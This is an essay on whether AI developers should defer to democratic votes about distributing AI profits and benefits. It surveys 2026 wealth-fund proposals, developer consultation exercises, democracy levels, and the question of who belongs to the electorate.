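# Deference to democratic decisions about the benefits of AI, before and after superhuman AI

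## The decision at issue and the terms it needs

Advanced artificial intelligence may produce very large gains, and somebody has to decide who receives them. One proposal is that the companies building the most capable systems should defer to democracy on this. They would leave the decision to a procedure that gives everyone in the group an equal say, whether directly, through elected representatives or through a randomly chosen assembly, and would follow the result even if their executives would have chosen differently. Some supporters think companies should defer only temporarily, because an AI system might one day make such decisions better than any electorate does.

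Suppose that a developer (a company that builds the most capable AI systems, together with the people who control it) ends a year with a profit as large as the budget of a mid-sized country. It can pay the money to its shareholders. It can endow its own foundation, whose staff pick the causes. It can send the money to people abroad, who may need it more than anyone at home but cannot vote in the country where the company is based. Or it can pay into a public fund that a legislature has set up, which leaves the choice of recipients to the legislature.

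AI benefits include anything that advanced AI yields and that people can share out. The simplest case is money, such as profits. The term also covers company shares, access to AI systems (such as a free chatbot account) and to the computing power they run on, and the goods and services they produce, such as a new drug.

### Who was deciding in 2026

Versions of all four options were under discussion in 2026. OpenAI published an early plan that April, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which lists ideas for governments facing much more capable AI. The most relevant here is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder, in *Less work, equal pay*, reported that OpenAI also wants higher taxes on capital gains at the top, corporate taxes on lasting AI profits and taxes related to automated labour.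 Who would pay into the fund remained open. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, reports OpenAI's suggestion that governments settle the fund's initial financing jointly with the companies, which would give a developer a say in the size of its own contribution.

OpenAI invited the public to choose among its ideas "through the democratic process" and opened an inbox for comments. By 9 June it had received more than 400 comments, closed the inbox and begun to review candidates for research grants of up to $100,000. This is consultation, which means asking people for their views while keeping the power to decide. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, read the document as self-promotion by a company under pressure from competitors and from its upcoming stock market listing. That may well be right about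 the motive, but a public fund could be a good idea even if OpenAI gains by proposing it.

On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill that would require the largest AI companies to pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in stock. Fortune (2026) put the threshold at $200 million in annual sales. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, a seven-member commission would manage the shares and use their votes to block company decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. At current valuations the fund would hold about $7 trillion, and an annual payout of 5 per cent would give everyone in America a little over $1,000.

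Sanders's office adds that if AI valuations fell, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the stock. A fund that owned half the companies' shares would bear half of any fall in their value, and a payout set at 5 per cent would shrink too.

The argument for the bill is that developers trained their AI systems on the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment, so the wealth "must benefit humanity", as Sanders concludes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. By that reasoning, if humanity supplied the raw material, all of humanity has a claim to the wealth, but the bill would pay only Americans. The bill had not advanced in Congress by 2 July, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026).

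President Trump has also raised the idea of public ownership. In June he told reporters that companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, an idea that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly raised with him in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice-President Vance described a preference for "pre-distribution", in which people get a stake in advance instead of cash afterwards. On 2 July, the Financial Times reported early talks in which OpenAI suggested that leading AI companies each put 5 per cent of their equity into a vehicle like Alaska's oil fund. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, calculated that OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion, based on investors' $852 billion valuation of the company in March.

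A yearly payout of 5 per cent on $42.6 billion would be about $2.1 billion, or roughly $6 for each American. If every company that the Sanders bill would tax gave 5 per cent of its stock instead of 50, the fund would hold about $700 billion and pay each American about $100 a year.

The two plans differ just as much in who decides. Under the bill, Congress sets terms that the companies must obey, whereas in the talks officials and executives bargain, and a company can walk away. Thubron noted that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's main rival, was reportedly not taking part. The elected government's role in the bargaining gives the deal some democratic legitimacy, but nobody would have voted on it unless it went to Congress, as the Financial Times's sources thought it might have to. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* also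 raises the worry that a government holding shares has a reason to rescue the companies with taxpayers' money. In August, Zuckerman (2026) suggested in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a fund might mainly shield AI companies from regulation and competition. He also reported economists' warning that a government in deficit would have to borrow to finance such a fund, though this is a stronger objection to buying shares than to accepting them as a gift.

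Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published his own views in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects growth to come easily and sharing it to be the hard part. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, he would consider investment accounts for everyone, or a universal basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He also worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both. The company's accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026), ties each measure to the unemployment rate. Investment accounts, funded partly with shares in AI companies, would start now, with unemployment at about 5 per cent. Basic income and sovereign wealth funds are candidates only if unemployment passes its historical peaks, and Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate" them.

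In October 2026 AP's *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* described Anthropic's pledge, subject to stockholders' approval, to give 5 per cent of the company to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund will be a limited-liability company inside Anthropic, so it need not pay out at least 5 per cent of its endowment each year, as a charitable foundation must, and it can disclose less. AP found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had settled who would determine the beneficiaries. Separately, Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, as Fortune reported in June. Anthropic's chief executive asks for legislated taxes, but the company has for now committed these shares to a fund it controls. The public fund that might have received them was still only a bill and a subject of talks, according to the latest reports.

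People outside the United States fare worst. Amodei would spread AI's gains through a coalition of democracies, using trade policy and joint approval of new drugs. Bostrom (2025) proposes "open global investment", under which companies would develop the most advanced AI and people all over the world would hold their shares. By itself, this would mainly benefit foreigners with savings.

### What people would hold afterwards

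The proposals also differ in how much control they give ordinary people over the capital that produces the income, and Trammell and Ho (2026) rank them on that basis in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. They consider an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to include robots that can do physical work.

Philanthropy gives people no control over the machines. A universal basic income gives them very little, because they receive cash and can influence the machines only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate the owners. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state is a shareholder, so it can vote on company decisions and collect dividends wherever the company moves. "Universal basic capital" gives the shares to citizens directly. For the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine equipment with a switch that lets each citizen-owner shut down a piece of it, much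 as workers can now go on strike. This ranking from least to most control is rough, as they admit, since a well-run public fund voting as one large shareholder might give citizens more influence than millions of scattered small holdings.

Control matters because, once firms no longer need people's work, cash payments last only as long as those who own the machines and run the state keep making them. Trammell and Ho think this fear may be overdone, because every rich country already supports large groups, above all the elderly, whose labour earns little in the market. They know of nobody who proposes relying on a lasting arrangement among the rich to give voluntarily.

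They start from a state that has already raised the money, so they don't discuss the developer's choice, but their ranking is still relevant to it. A developer that gives away cash this year will still hold all its shares when it faces the same choice next year. If it gives away voting shares instead, other people will have a part in every later decision.

### The terms

Something has instrumental value when it is good because of its results, as a visit to the dentist is. It has non-instrumental value (many writers say "intrinsic") when it is good apart from its results, as most people think friendship is. A vote on AI benefits could have both. It might produce fairer shares, and it might matter that people had a say even if the shares were no fairer.

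Power over others is legitimate when it is morally permissible to hold and enforce it. A town council and a protection racket both collect money from shopkeepers under threat, but only the council does so legitimately. Authority is a right to decide that gives others a duty to comply. A referee has this right, so players must carry on even after a wrong offside call. A person can use power permissibly without having authority, as when someone wrestles the car keys from a drunken friend.

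Aggregation turns many people's votes, preferences or judgements into one collective decision, and the method can matter as much as the votes. Nine colleagues are choosing lunch. Four rank Thai first, then Indian, then pizza; three rank pizza first, then Indian, then Thai; two rank Indian first, then pizza, then Thai. If they count first choices, Thai wins with four. If they compare the options in pairs, Indian wins, beating Thai five to four and pizza six to three, although it had the fewest first choices.

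Epistocracy is rule by those who know best. A climbing party that lets its guide pick the route is a small, harmless example, though the climbers hired the guide and can leave. In an "AI epistocracy", an AI system has the guide's role.

### What a superhuman system would have to be good at

Here, a superhuman system is an AI that judges the matter in question better than any human or human group. The matter is how to distribute the benefits of AI, and the groups include electorates, parliaments and citizens' assemblies, whose members vary widely in how much they have read. OpenAI's term "superintelligence" refers instead to general ability. The Decoder quotes its definition as systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them".

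Dividing a fund well takes skill in prediction and in weighing people's claims against each other. Someone who can foresee how paying everyone $1,000 would affect rents or people's willingness to work will divide the fund better than someone who cannot, and a machine might well become the best forecaster available. But knowing all the facts about the claimants does not settle how to rank their claims. Suppose they are a translator who lost her job to AI, an investor who risked his savings on it when few others would, a novelist whose books are in the training data, and a farmer abroad who has gained nothing so far and needs the money most.

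Korinek and Lockwood (2026) study how states could raise revenue once AGI systems produce most of what has economic value. They treat the tax on those systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a stock that is still growing, and find that the tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. Even a machine that solves the equations perfectly can't calculate a tax rate until someone supplies the discount rate, and choosing that rate partly means judging how much people today should give up for those who come later.

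The best AI systems of late 2026 are strongest at work whose results can be checked. Amodei wrote in June that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He described similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics, finance and law, and said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had upended cybersecurity. OpenAI says that AI systems once handled tasks that take a person minutes, now handle tasks that take hours, and will go on to handle projects that take several months. These are developers' descriptions of their own products, and even taken at face value they concern work that can be checked, such as whether a program runs or a proof holds. There is no comparable way to check whether a division is fair, so success in code and mathematics is weak evidence of good judgement about who should get what. It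 is still some evidence, because many disputes over distribution are really disputes about facts.

### Three questions

No AI system is currently clearly superhuman in this sense. Whether developers should defer to democratic decisions about AI benefits now depends on what today's companies and electorates are like, and on whether company boards have any better claim to decide than voters do.

Before anyone can test whether a machine could decide better than a vote, someone has to say what "better" means among people who disagree about what fairness requires.

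If a machine could divide the benefits of AI more fairly than a vote would, whether it should decide would depend on why votes matter. A person who favours votes only for their results has no reason left to prefer them once a machine reliably produces better ones. Someone who thinks an equal say matters in itself can accept that the machine's division would be fairer and still deny that it has any authority to impose it.

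## What it means to defer, and to which people

A developer can respond to a public decision in four ways: it can do as it likes within the law, consult the public, treat the public's view as evidence, or defer. The differences show only when the developer and the public disagree. Suppose a company has $10 billion to give away, and its executives believe the money will do the most good in poor countries, but a fair national vote favours equal payments to everyone at home.

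A company that merely obeys the law checks whether Congress has turned the result into a statute. If Congress has, the company pays, though it may lobby for repeal. If not, the company sends the money abroad.

A company that consults people promises only to listen to them. Its staff can read the arguments for payments at home, perhaps publish a reply, and still send the money abroad.

A company that treats the vote as evidence asks how likely its executives are to be mistaken. Suppose they were 80 per cent sure before the vote that the money should go abroad, and they think votes on such questions pick the better option 60 per cent of the time. If the vote goes against them, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lowers their confidence to about 73 per cent, so they still send the money abroad. They would keep it at home only if they thought such votes were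 right more than 80 per cent of the time. When there are two options, a vote treated purely as evidence changes the decision only if the executives trust it more than they trusted their own view.

A company that defers makes the payments at home even if its executives believe the voters were wrong. They can still say so in public and campaign for a different result next time. The vote gives the company a reason to comply that doesn't depend on whether the voters chose well. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such reasons "content-independent". A promise also gives a reason of this kind, so someone who has promised to come to dinner goes even if a better invitation arrives.

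### A scale for handing over power

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "Democracy Levels" for grading how much power an organisation has given up. The idea comes partly from the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

At level 0 the company decides alone. At level 1 it chooses when to run a democratic process, what to ask and how to interpret the answer. At level 2 the participants make a decision specific enough to carry out, and the company must carry it out unless it amends or vetoes it under rules it set beforehand. At level 3 the company cannot veto a decision that is feasible, lawful and within the scope of the question. At level 4 the binding process starts automatically when some condition is met, such as annual profits passing $10 billion. At level 5 democratic bodies also control when and how such processes run.

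Consulting the public and weighing evidence both belong at level 1, because the company keeps the power to do what it likes with the answer, however carefully its executives listen. At level 2, the public's answer stands unless the company can give a reason of a kind it announced in advance. Deference begins at level 3. Obeying the law has no level of its own, because the law limits the power a company could hand over.

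The top two levels matter a great deal for AI benefits because a company at level 3 still chooses when to bind itself. It could hold binding votes on $50 million a year and decide about the other billions in private.

Besides power, Ovadya and colleagues assess whether participants represent the relevant population, whether they know enough and have time to deliberate, whether the company is able to bind itself, and whether outsiders accept the process. Power and representativeness don't always go together, as two processes at Meta, the owner of Facebook, show. Its Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative but only inform the company, which puts them at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against moving up the levels too fast, because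 a company could bind itself to the decisions of uninformed or unrepresentative participants.

### What developers have tried

OpenAI's first attempt began in May 2023 with *Democratic inputs to AI*, a call for proposals that offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design a democratic process for setting rules for AI systems and try it on at least 500 people. The suggested questions all concerned model behaviour, such as whether a chatbot should ever give medical advice. OpenAI said a democratic process could also address how benefits are distributed, but it limited the grants to model behaviour because it could test changes there directly. It did not intend the experiments to be binding, "at least for now".

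OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes the work of ten teams, chosen by a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries. Many teams found that people's opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. That is tolerable in decisions about a chatbot's manners, which a company can reverse the next month, but much less so in decisions about money that someone will already have spent. Some teams found that participants they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, and most had serious difficulty reaching people with little digital access. Any online vote on AI benefits would have the same trouble, and would tend to miss some of the people who need the money most. The grants led OpenAI to set up a research team, Collective Alignment, to build a system for collecting public input. Since the grant teams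 were testing methods, the exercise barely rises above level 0.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an experiment from the same year in which the company asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for large groups to make decisions. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and users found them equally helpful. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

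Staff made many of the choices that shaped the result. They decided to ask only Americans who had recently discussed and read about generative AI. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements it judged irrelevant, badly worded, technically infeasible or otherwise faulty, which left 275. Anthropic merged similar statements and reworded them to suit its training method. It published all of these choices and admitted to doubts about some of them, which is more disclosure than most consultations offer.

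One of Anthropic's choices was to keep only statements that had enough support within both of the main opinion groups. It therefore dropped a statement that would have an AI put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another that would have it do the opposite. A chatbot's rules can leave out a question on which people disagree, but this approach would not work for a decision about benefits. If half of the voters want a fund shared by need and half by contribution, its managers can't drop both proposals, because they have to pay somebody.

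The two models were for research, though Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses in training a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues grade the exercise as arguably a move from level 0 to level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed its criteria for merging, rewording and rejecting statements beforehand, and level 3 if Anthropic had also made a binding commitment to adopt the results.

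Anthropic has since written a far longer document to shape its models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It thanks Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers, and lists several Claude models among the contributors. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, objects that Anthropic is still the one who decides, and that such a thorough document makes questions the public ought to be debating look settled.

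For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. It compared their rankings with those of an AI model that applied the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its systems should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI chose the prompts and had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

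Staff and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. An internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. Changes to rules higher in OpenAI's hierarchy were less likely to be adopted, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. This is also level 1, and OpenAI was open about the method's limits.

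Only one of the four exercises was about benefits. In April 2025 OpenAI set up a commission to advise on the philanthropy of the nonprofit that oversees the company. Its five members included Dolores Huerta, a veteran labour organiser, and Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors. They had 90 days and, The Decoder reported, were asked to concentrate on California. According to OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), they heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations that "represent over 7 million Americans". Those 7 million are people connected with the organisations, and few of them can have known that anyone was speaking for them. The commission itself chose whom to approach.

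The commission went well beyond charity, suggesting a trial "AI dividend" in a tribal or rural region where automation had displaced workers, and regional hubs where local institutions would help set funding priorities. Participants in one Southern California listening session asked that communities "meaningfully govern" how the money was distributed. People across the sessions complained that consultation too often comes after the decisions. The commission agreed, writing that "AI governance, AI philanthropy, and AI benefit must themselves become democratic".

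The recommendations did not bind OpenAI, as Newsday noted at the time, and OpenAI's board thanked the commission for "valuable input" without promising to adopt any of them. The day after the report came out, the company announced a $50 million fund for nonprofit and community organisations. It gave $40.5 million to 208 American groups in December 2025 and later awarded the other $9.5 million, which Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits* described as directed by the board. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* promised another $50 million for 2026, out of at least $1 billion that the foundation planned to invest over the following year. The people the commission consulted thus had some influence over the purpose of about a twentieth of that year's planned spending, but they had no vote on it and no say in how large that share would be.

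### Where the definition strains

Deferring is straightforward when there is a clear decision to follow, but often there isn't one. Congress may pass no law about AI benefits because its members are content to leave them to the owners, because they are deadlocked, or because they haven't yet considered the subject. Only the first of these amounts to a decision. A company that has lobbied against a bill also has weak grounds for treating the bill's failure as permission.

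If there is no democratic decision to follow yet, a developer can still leave the choice to the people who ought to make it. It can set money or shares aside until the legislature acts. It can also give the money to the US Treasury without being asked, since the Treasury has accepted gifts from the public since 1843 and Congress decides how to spend them. But waiting for a decision means that people the money would have helped this year go without it. A developer that decides the need is too urgent to wait may well be right, but it is then using its own judgement rather than deferring.

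Suppose voters approve a dividend for everyone except the members of one religion, who had equal votes and lost. A developer that treats the result of any vote as binding would have to exclude them from the payments, and few supporters of democracy would want that.

People can lose a vote without being wronged. One of OpenAI's grant teams found that in every session a few people thought it wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them each time. They lost an argument about policy, but a vote that takes away people's dividend because of their religion also takes away their standing as equals, which is a large part of why everyone had a vote. Many real proposals are harder to classify, such as a dividend for citizens only, which would exclude immigrants who pay taxes.

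If the developer decides which democratic results are acceptable, it takes back the discretion it was meant to give up. It can avoid this by naming the exceptions beforehand and leaving a court to apply them. Most democracies already have courts that can protect minorities against a majority, so deferring to a legislature normally includes deferring to the judges who can overrule it. If the courts also fail, the developer can still refuse to administer an unjust scheme, but that doesn't entitle it to impose its own.

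Deception is a different problem because it casts doubt on whether the voters made the decision at all. If they choose a plan because campaigners promised them $10,000 each, when the true figure is $1,000, they have voted for something that was never on offer. But almost every campaign contains some falsehood, so a developer allowed to ignore any vote in which somebody lied could ignore almost every vote. Whether it should defer depends partly on how close the result was, whether an independent body has confirmed the deception, and how soon people can vote again. A sensible developer would start paying the dividend, which it can stop later, and delay any permanent transfer of shares until a court has ruled. If the developer spread the falsehood itself, perhaps with the help of an unusually persuasive AI system, following the result means following its own wishes.

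So "binding whatever its content" is slightly too strong. A developer defers if it follows the verdict within limits that it accepted beforehand and that someone else applies. Level 3 already roughly fits this description, since it requires only that the decision be lawful, feasible and within the scope of the question.

### Who may vote

All of this assumes that the electorate has already been chosen. In the exercises so far, the developers or their advisers chose it. Anthropic asked Americans who followed the news about AI, and OpenAI asked people who could read English. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but the fund that grew out of the commission's work accepts applications only from American charities that work mainly in the United States, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities*.

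A vote can't settle who belongs to the demos, the people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. Someone would first have to decide who could vote on that question, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

One solution is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects. Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends in turn on who the voters are. If Americans vote to keep the money at home, a farmer in Malawi gets nothing, and on a narrow reading the decision has not affected her, so she has no claim to a vote. Goodin concluded that the principle makes sense only if it includes everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for most large questions means nearly everyone on Earth. In case a world electorate is impractical,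 he also considered limiting what each electorate may do to outsiders.

His argument applies unusually well to the division of AI benefits, because a developer could send money to almost anyone. But the principle seems to apply too broadly. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all of their lives, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it, because her hand in marriage is hers to give. The same objection applies to AI profits only if they belong wholly to the company or country that would be giving them away. If Sanders's argument about training data is right, the farmer may be asking for something that is partly hers.

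The all-subjected principle is narrower, giving a say to everyone over whom a government exercises coercive power. Arash Abizadeh used a version of it in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008). He argued that a state must justify its coercion democratically to everyone it coerces, and that border guards coerce foreigners as well as citizens. He concluded that a state owes foreigners a say in its border policy, and that the demos does not naturally end at the border. David Miller replied that a guard who closes one route but leaves people free to do many other things prevents them from entering without coercing them.

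Who should have a say over AI benefits depends on what the developer is sharing. A tax on American companies coerces people and firms in America, but not a Malawian farmer who receives none of the proceeds. The principle therefore favours a national vote that includes resident foreigners, who pay taxes but usually can't vote. Access to computing power is different because the United States exercises power over people outside its borders when it restricts the sale of advanced chips and threatens foreign companies with penalties for reselling them. Under Abizadeh's argument, those people would have a say in the restrictions, even if they had none in how the tax proceeds are distributed.

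Miller has also made the best-known case for leaving such decisions to nations. *Democracy's Domain* (2009) argues that a demos must be able to function democratically, and that including everyone whose interests are affected, or everyone who is coerced, cannot guarantee this. Voters have to trust the other side to listen to arguments, to give up power when it loses and to reciprocate later. Such trust is more likely among people who share an identity and expect to keep governing themselves together than among several billion strangers assembled for a single vote. In earlier work, Miller also argued that members of a nation owe one another more than they owe outsiders, rather as members of a family do.

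The argument from trust is stronger than the argument from partiality, although Americans are an awkward example of it because they distrust one another a good deal. The argument from partiality depends on treating the benefits of AI as a national product. American universities, power stations and courts helped create those benefits, but so did Dutch chip-printing machines, Taiwanese factories and paying customers in many countries. There is also a practical worry that a company able to move its headquarters can choose which nation it defers to.

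Miller's position also gives only limited support to people who would keep everything at home. He thinks rich nations have a duty to help secure basic human rights everywhere, though no duty to make the world equal. The World Bank sets the extreme poverty line at $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year, adjusted for local prices. A nation could be entitled to decide by itself and still be wrong to ignore someone living on half that amount.

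### What a national vote could cost people abroad

Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. A $1,000 payment then adds ln(1,500/500), or about 1.099, for someone living on $500 a year, and ln(51,000/50,000), or about 0.0198, for someone living on $50,000. The payment is worth about 55 times as much to the poorer person. The ratio would be about 100 for a single extra dollar, but it is lower for $1,000 because the payment triples the poorer person's income, and each dollar adds less as income rises.

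The exact ratio depends on the formula relating wellbeing to income. If wellbeing rose with the square root of income, the ratio would be about 7. If the value of an extra dollar fell faster than the logarithm implies, the ratio could be in the hundreds. Delivering money to remote places also costs something. Still, under the logarithmic assumption, a voter who cares ten times as much about a compatriot as about a foreigner should prefer to send the $1,000 abroad, because the benefit there, even divided by ten, is more than five times the benefit at home.

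The Sanders fund would pay each American about $1,000 a year, or some $350 billion in total. Divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, the same money would come to about $43 each, which would raise the income of someone living on $500 a year by almost 9 per cent. An American earning $50,000 who received $43 instead of $1,000 would give up a gain of about 2 per cent. Nobody knows whether a world electorate would choose equal shares, but who votes could matter more than any detail of the fund's design.

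Foreign aid gives some idea of how much national electorates share with other countries in practice. The main donors in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gave $212 billion in official aid in 2024, according to its preliminary count. That was 0.33 per cent of their combined national income, less than half of the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent. The OECD expected aid to fall by a further 9 to 17 per cent in 2025. The United States gave 0.22 per cent in 2024 and closed its aid agency the following year. The Sanders fund's payout to Americans alone would exceed those donors' total aid in 2024.

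In the example, 0.33 per cent of a $50,000 income is $165. If all of it went to one person on $500, the next dollar would still be worth about 75 times as much to the recipient as to the giver. Most governments stop giving while this difference is still large.

That suggests, though not conclusively, that a national vote would keep nearly all AI benefits at home. Voters rarely decide on aid directly, and they may feel differently about a windfall than about their own taxes. Polls by KFF, a US research organisation, have also repeatedly found that Americans on average think foreign aid takes about a quarter of the federal budget, when it has taken about 1 per cent. Some voters might support more aid if they knew how small the share was.

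A developer that wants to defer and also wants foreigners to count could let a wider body decide how to divide part of the money. A small precedent is the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate, whose organisers picked 100 people from around the world by lottery. Dividing a gift requires less of the trust that Miller describes, because nobody has to hand over money after losing the vote. But the developer would have decided how much to give the assembly and how much to leave to the national legislature, so Americans could fairly complain that it had chosen the voters most likely to agree with it.

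## Whether developers should defer before superhuman systems exist

The case for deferring now has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Deciding who receives AI benefits is power over other people, on the scale of public policy.
2. Anyone with such power needs either a justification that the people affected could accept or results demonstrably better than the alternatives.
3. Developers have an interest in the outcome, and they have not shown that they judge better than the public who should get what.
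4. A democratic way of deciding exists, and people can correct its mistakes.
5. So developers should treat the democratic outcome as binding.

This can work even if voters aren't wise, as long as they have an equal say and the chance to reverse a bad choice. The public has neither over a company's board. The philosopher David Estlund is well known for defending a stricter version of the demand for a justification that people could accept. Critics have attacked all four premises, and some of their objections limit what the argument can establish.

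### Whether giving away profits is power over others

One might argue that a company giving away its own money isn't governing anybody. Nozick's defence of ownership in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* supports this. He imagined a million basketball fans each dropping 25 cents into a box for the player Wilt Chamberlain, making him $250,000 richer by the end of the season. If the fans were entitled to their money and gave it freely, Chamberlain is entitled to it, however unequal the result. A developer whose customers choose to pay $20 a month could make the same argument about its profits.

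But Nozick was arguing about what a state may force people to do, while the case for deference concerns what a developer ought to choose to do with its own money. A person can own a painting outright and still act badly by burning it. Someone who regards the Sanders bill as theft could therefore still think that developers should defer voluntarily.

Nozick's theory also protects only property that people acquired justly, and he added a proviso that taking ownership of something must not leave others worse off. Nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. A researcher who invents a drug may sell it on his own terms, because without him there would be no drug. Developers resemble the researcher more than the owner of the waterhole. Jobs lost to AI don't count against them either, because Nozick explicitly excluded losses caused by competition. A critic who accepts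 his theory has a stronger objection in the training data, since a company that took people's work without permission may not have acquired all of its product justly.

It also seems odd to ask a developer to hold a vote when nobody asks a billionaire to hold one before endowing a hospital. But the political theorist Rob Reich argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power. American donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income, so the public helps to pay for choices it did not make, and a foundation answers to neither customers nor voters. Reich still defended foundations, because they can pay for slow and risky experiments that companies and politicians avoid, and governments can then take up the ones that work. His defence applies much better to a foundation testing a new vaccine programme than to one that half a country depends on for income.

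The plausibility of the first premise therefore depends on the amount given. The premise is exaggerated for sums like the $1 billion the OpenAI Foundation plans to invest in a year, which is within the normal range for a big foundation. It is plausible for sums like the Sanders fund's annual payout, which would be some 350 times larger. For sums in between, much depends on whether recipients have other income, because a giver has more power over people who can't afford to lose the gift.

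*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) supports a sliding scale of this kind. The paper concerns automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or bail. It argues that private power over people's lives needs to be made legitimate for many of the same reasons that state power does. The appropriate method depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome the method is. By that standard, a $50 million grant programme might need only published criteria and a way to appeal, while a fund that pays people's living costs would need much more.

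### What could justify the power

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. The first is that AI creates no new need for legitimation. According to Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, he reasons that AI never has a pervasive impact by itself, because it always belongs to some institution that already has the relevant power. They reply that search engines and social networks could not exist without their algorithms, so the impact can't all come from the institution.

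The objection is even weaker for benefits, because the company holds the power and the public did not elect its directors. Himmelreich could answer that companies must already obey laws passed by elected legislatures. They must, but the law now leaves most decisions about profits to the owners, and the dispute is about how they should use that freedom.

Wielinga and Buijsman think people need a voice even when it doesn't improve the outcome. They follow the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated if others can set the conditions of their lives and they have no comparable control in return. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. An explanation of how the algorithm worked did not make participants think it fairer, but being able to discuss and change the division did, even though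 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing.

This suggests that a chance to object matters to people who don't end up objecting. Wielinga and Buijsman concede, though, that the participants may simply have learned that they couldn't improve on the division. The experiment also measured whether people thought a procedure was fair, and people can be wrong about that.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, set out what a defender of democracy would have to prove to justify letting the people affected by AI systems, rather than experts in ethics, choose the rules those systems follow. They start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about what is right, and even about whether there is a right answer. If somebody could prove that certain rules were correct, that would justify imposing them. Since nobody can, democrats hope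 that a fair procedure will justify the rules instead.

Some possible grounds for democracy are instrumental. People may know their own interests better than experts do, or a large group may be more likely to find the right answer. The second idea usually rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters rarely meet these conditions and that the theorem could apply to a group of experts too. They add that it assumes a correct answer exists, which democrats who appeal to deep disagreement may doubt.

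The non-instrumental case they find most promising is about coercion. For example, an AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat imposes its makers' values on its user. To argue from this to democratic control, one has to show that an AI's rules can coerce people, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could neither prevent nor justify it in some other way.

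Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties at every step. A user isn't coerced if she can easily switch to another assistant or buy the meat herself. Any democratic procedure relies on assumptions, such as equal votes, that some of the people affected might reject. Rules that everyone can accept may be too minimal to regulate anything.

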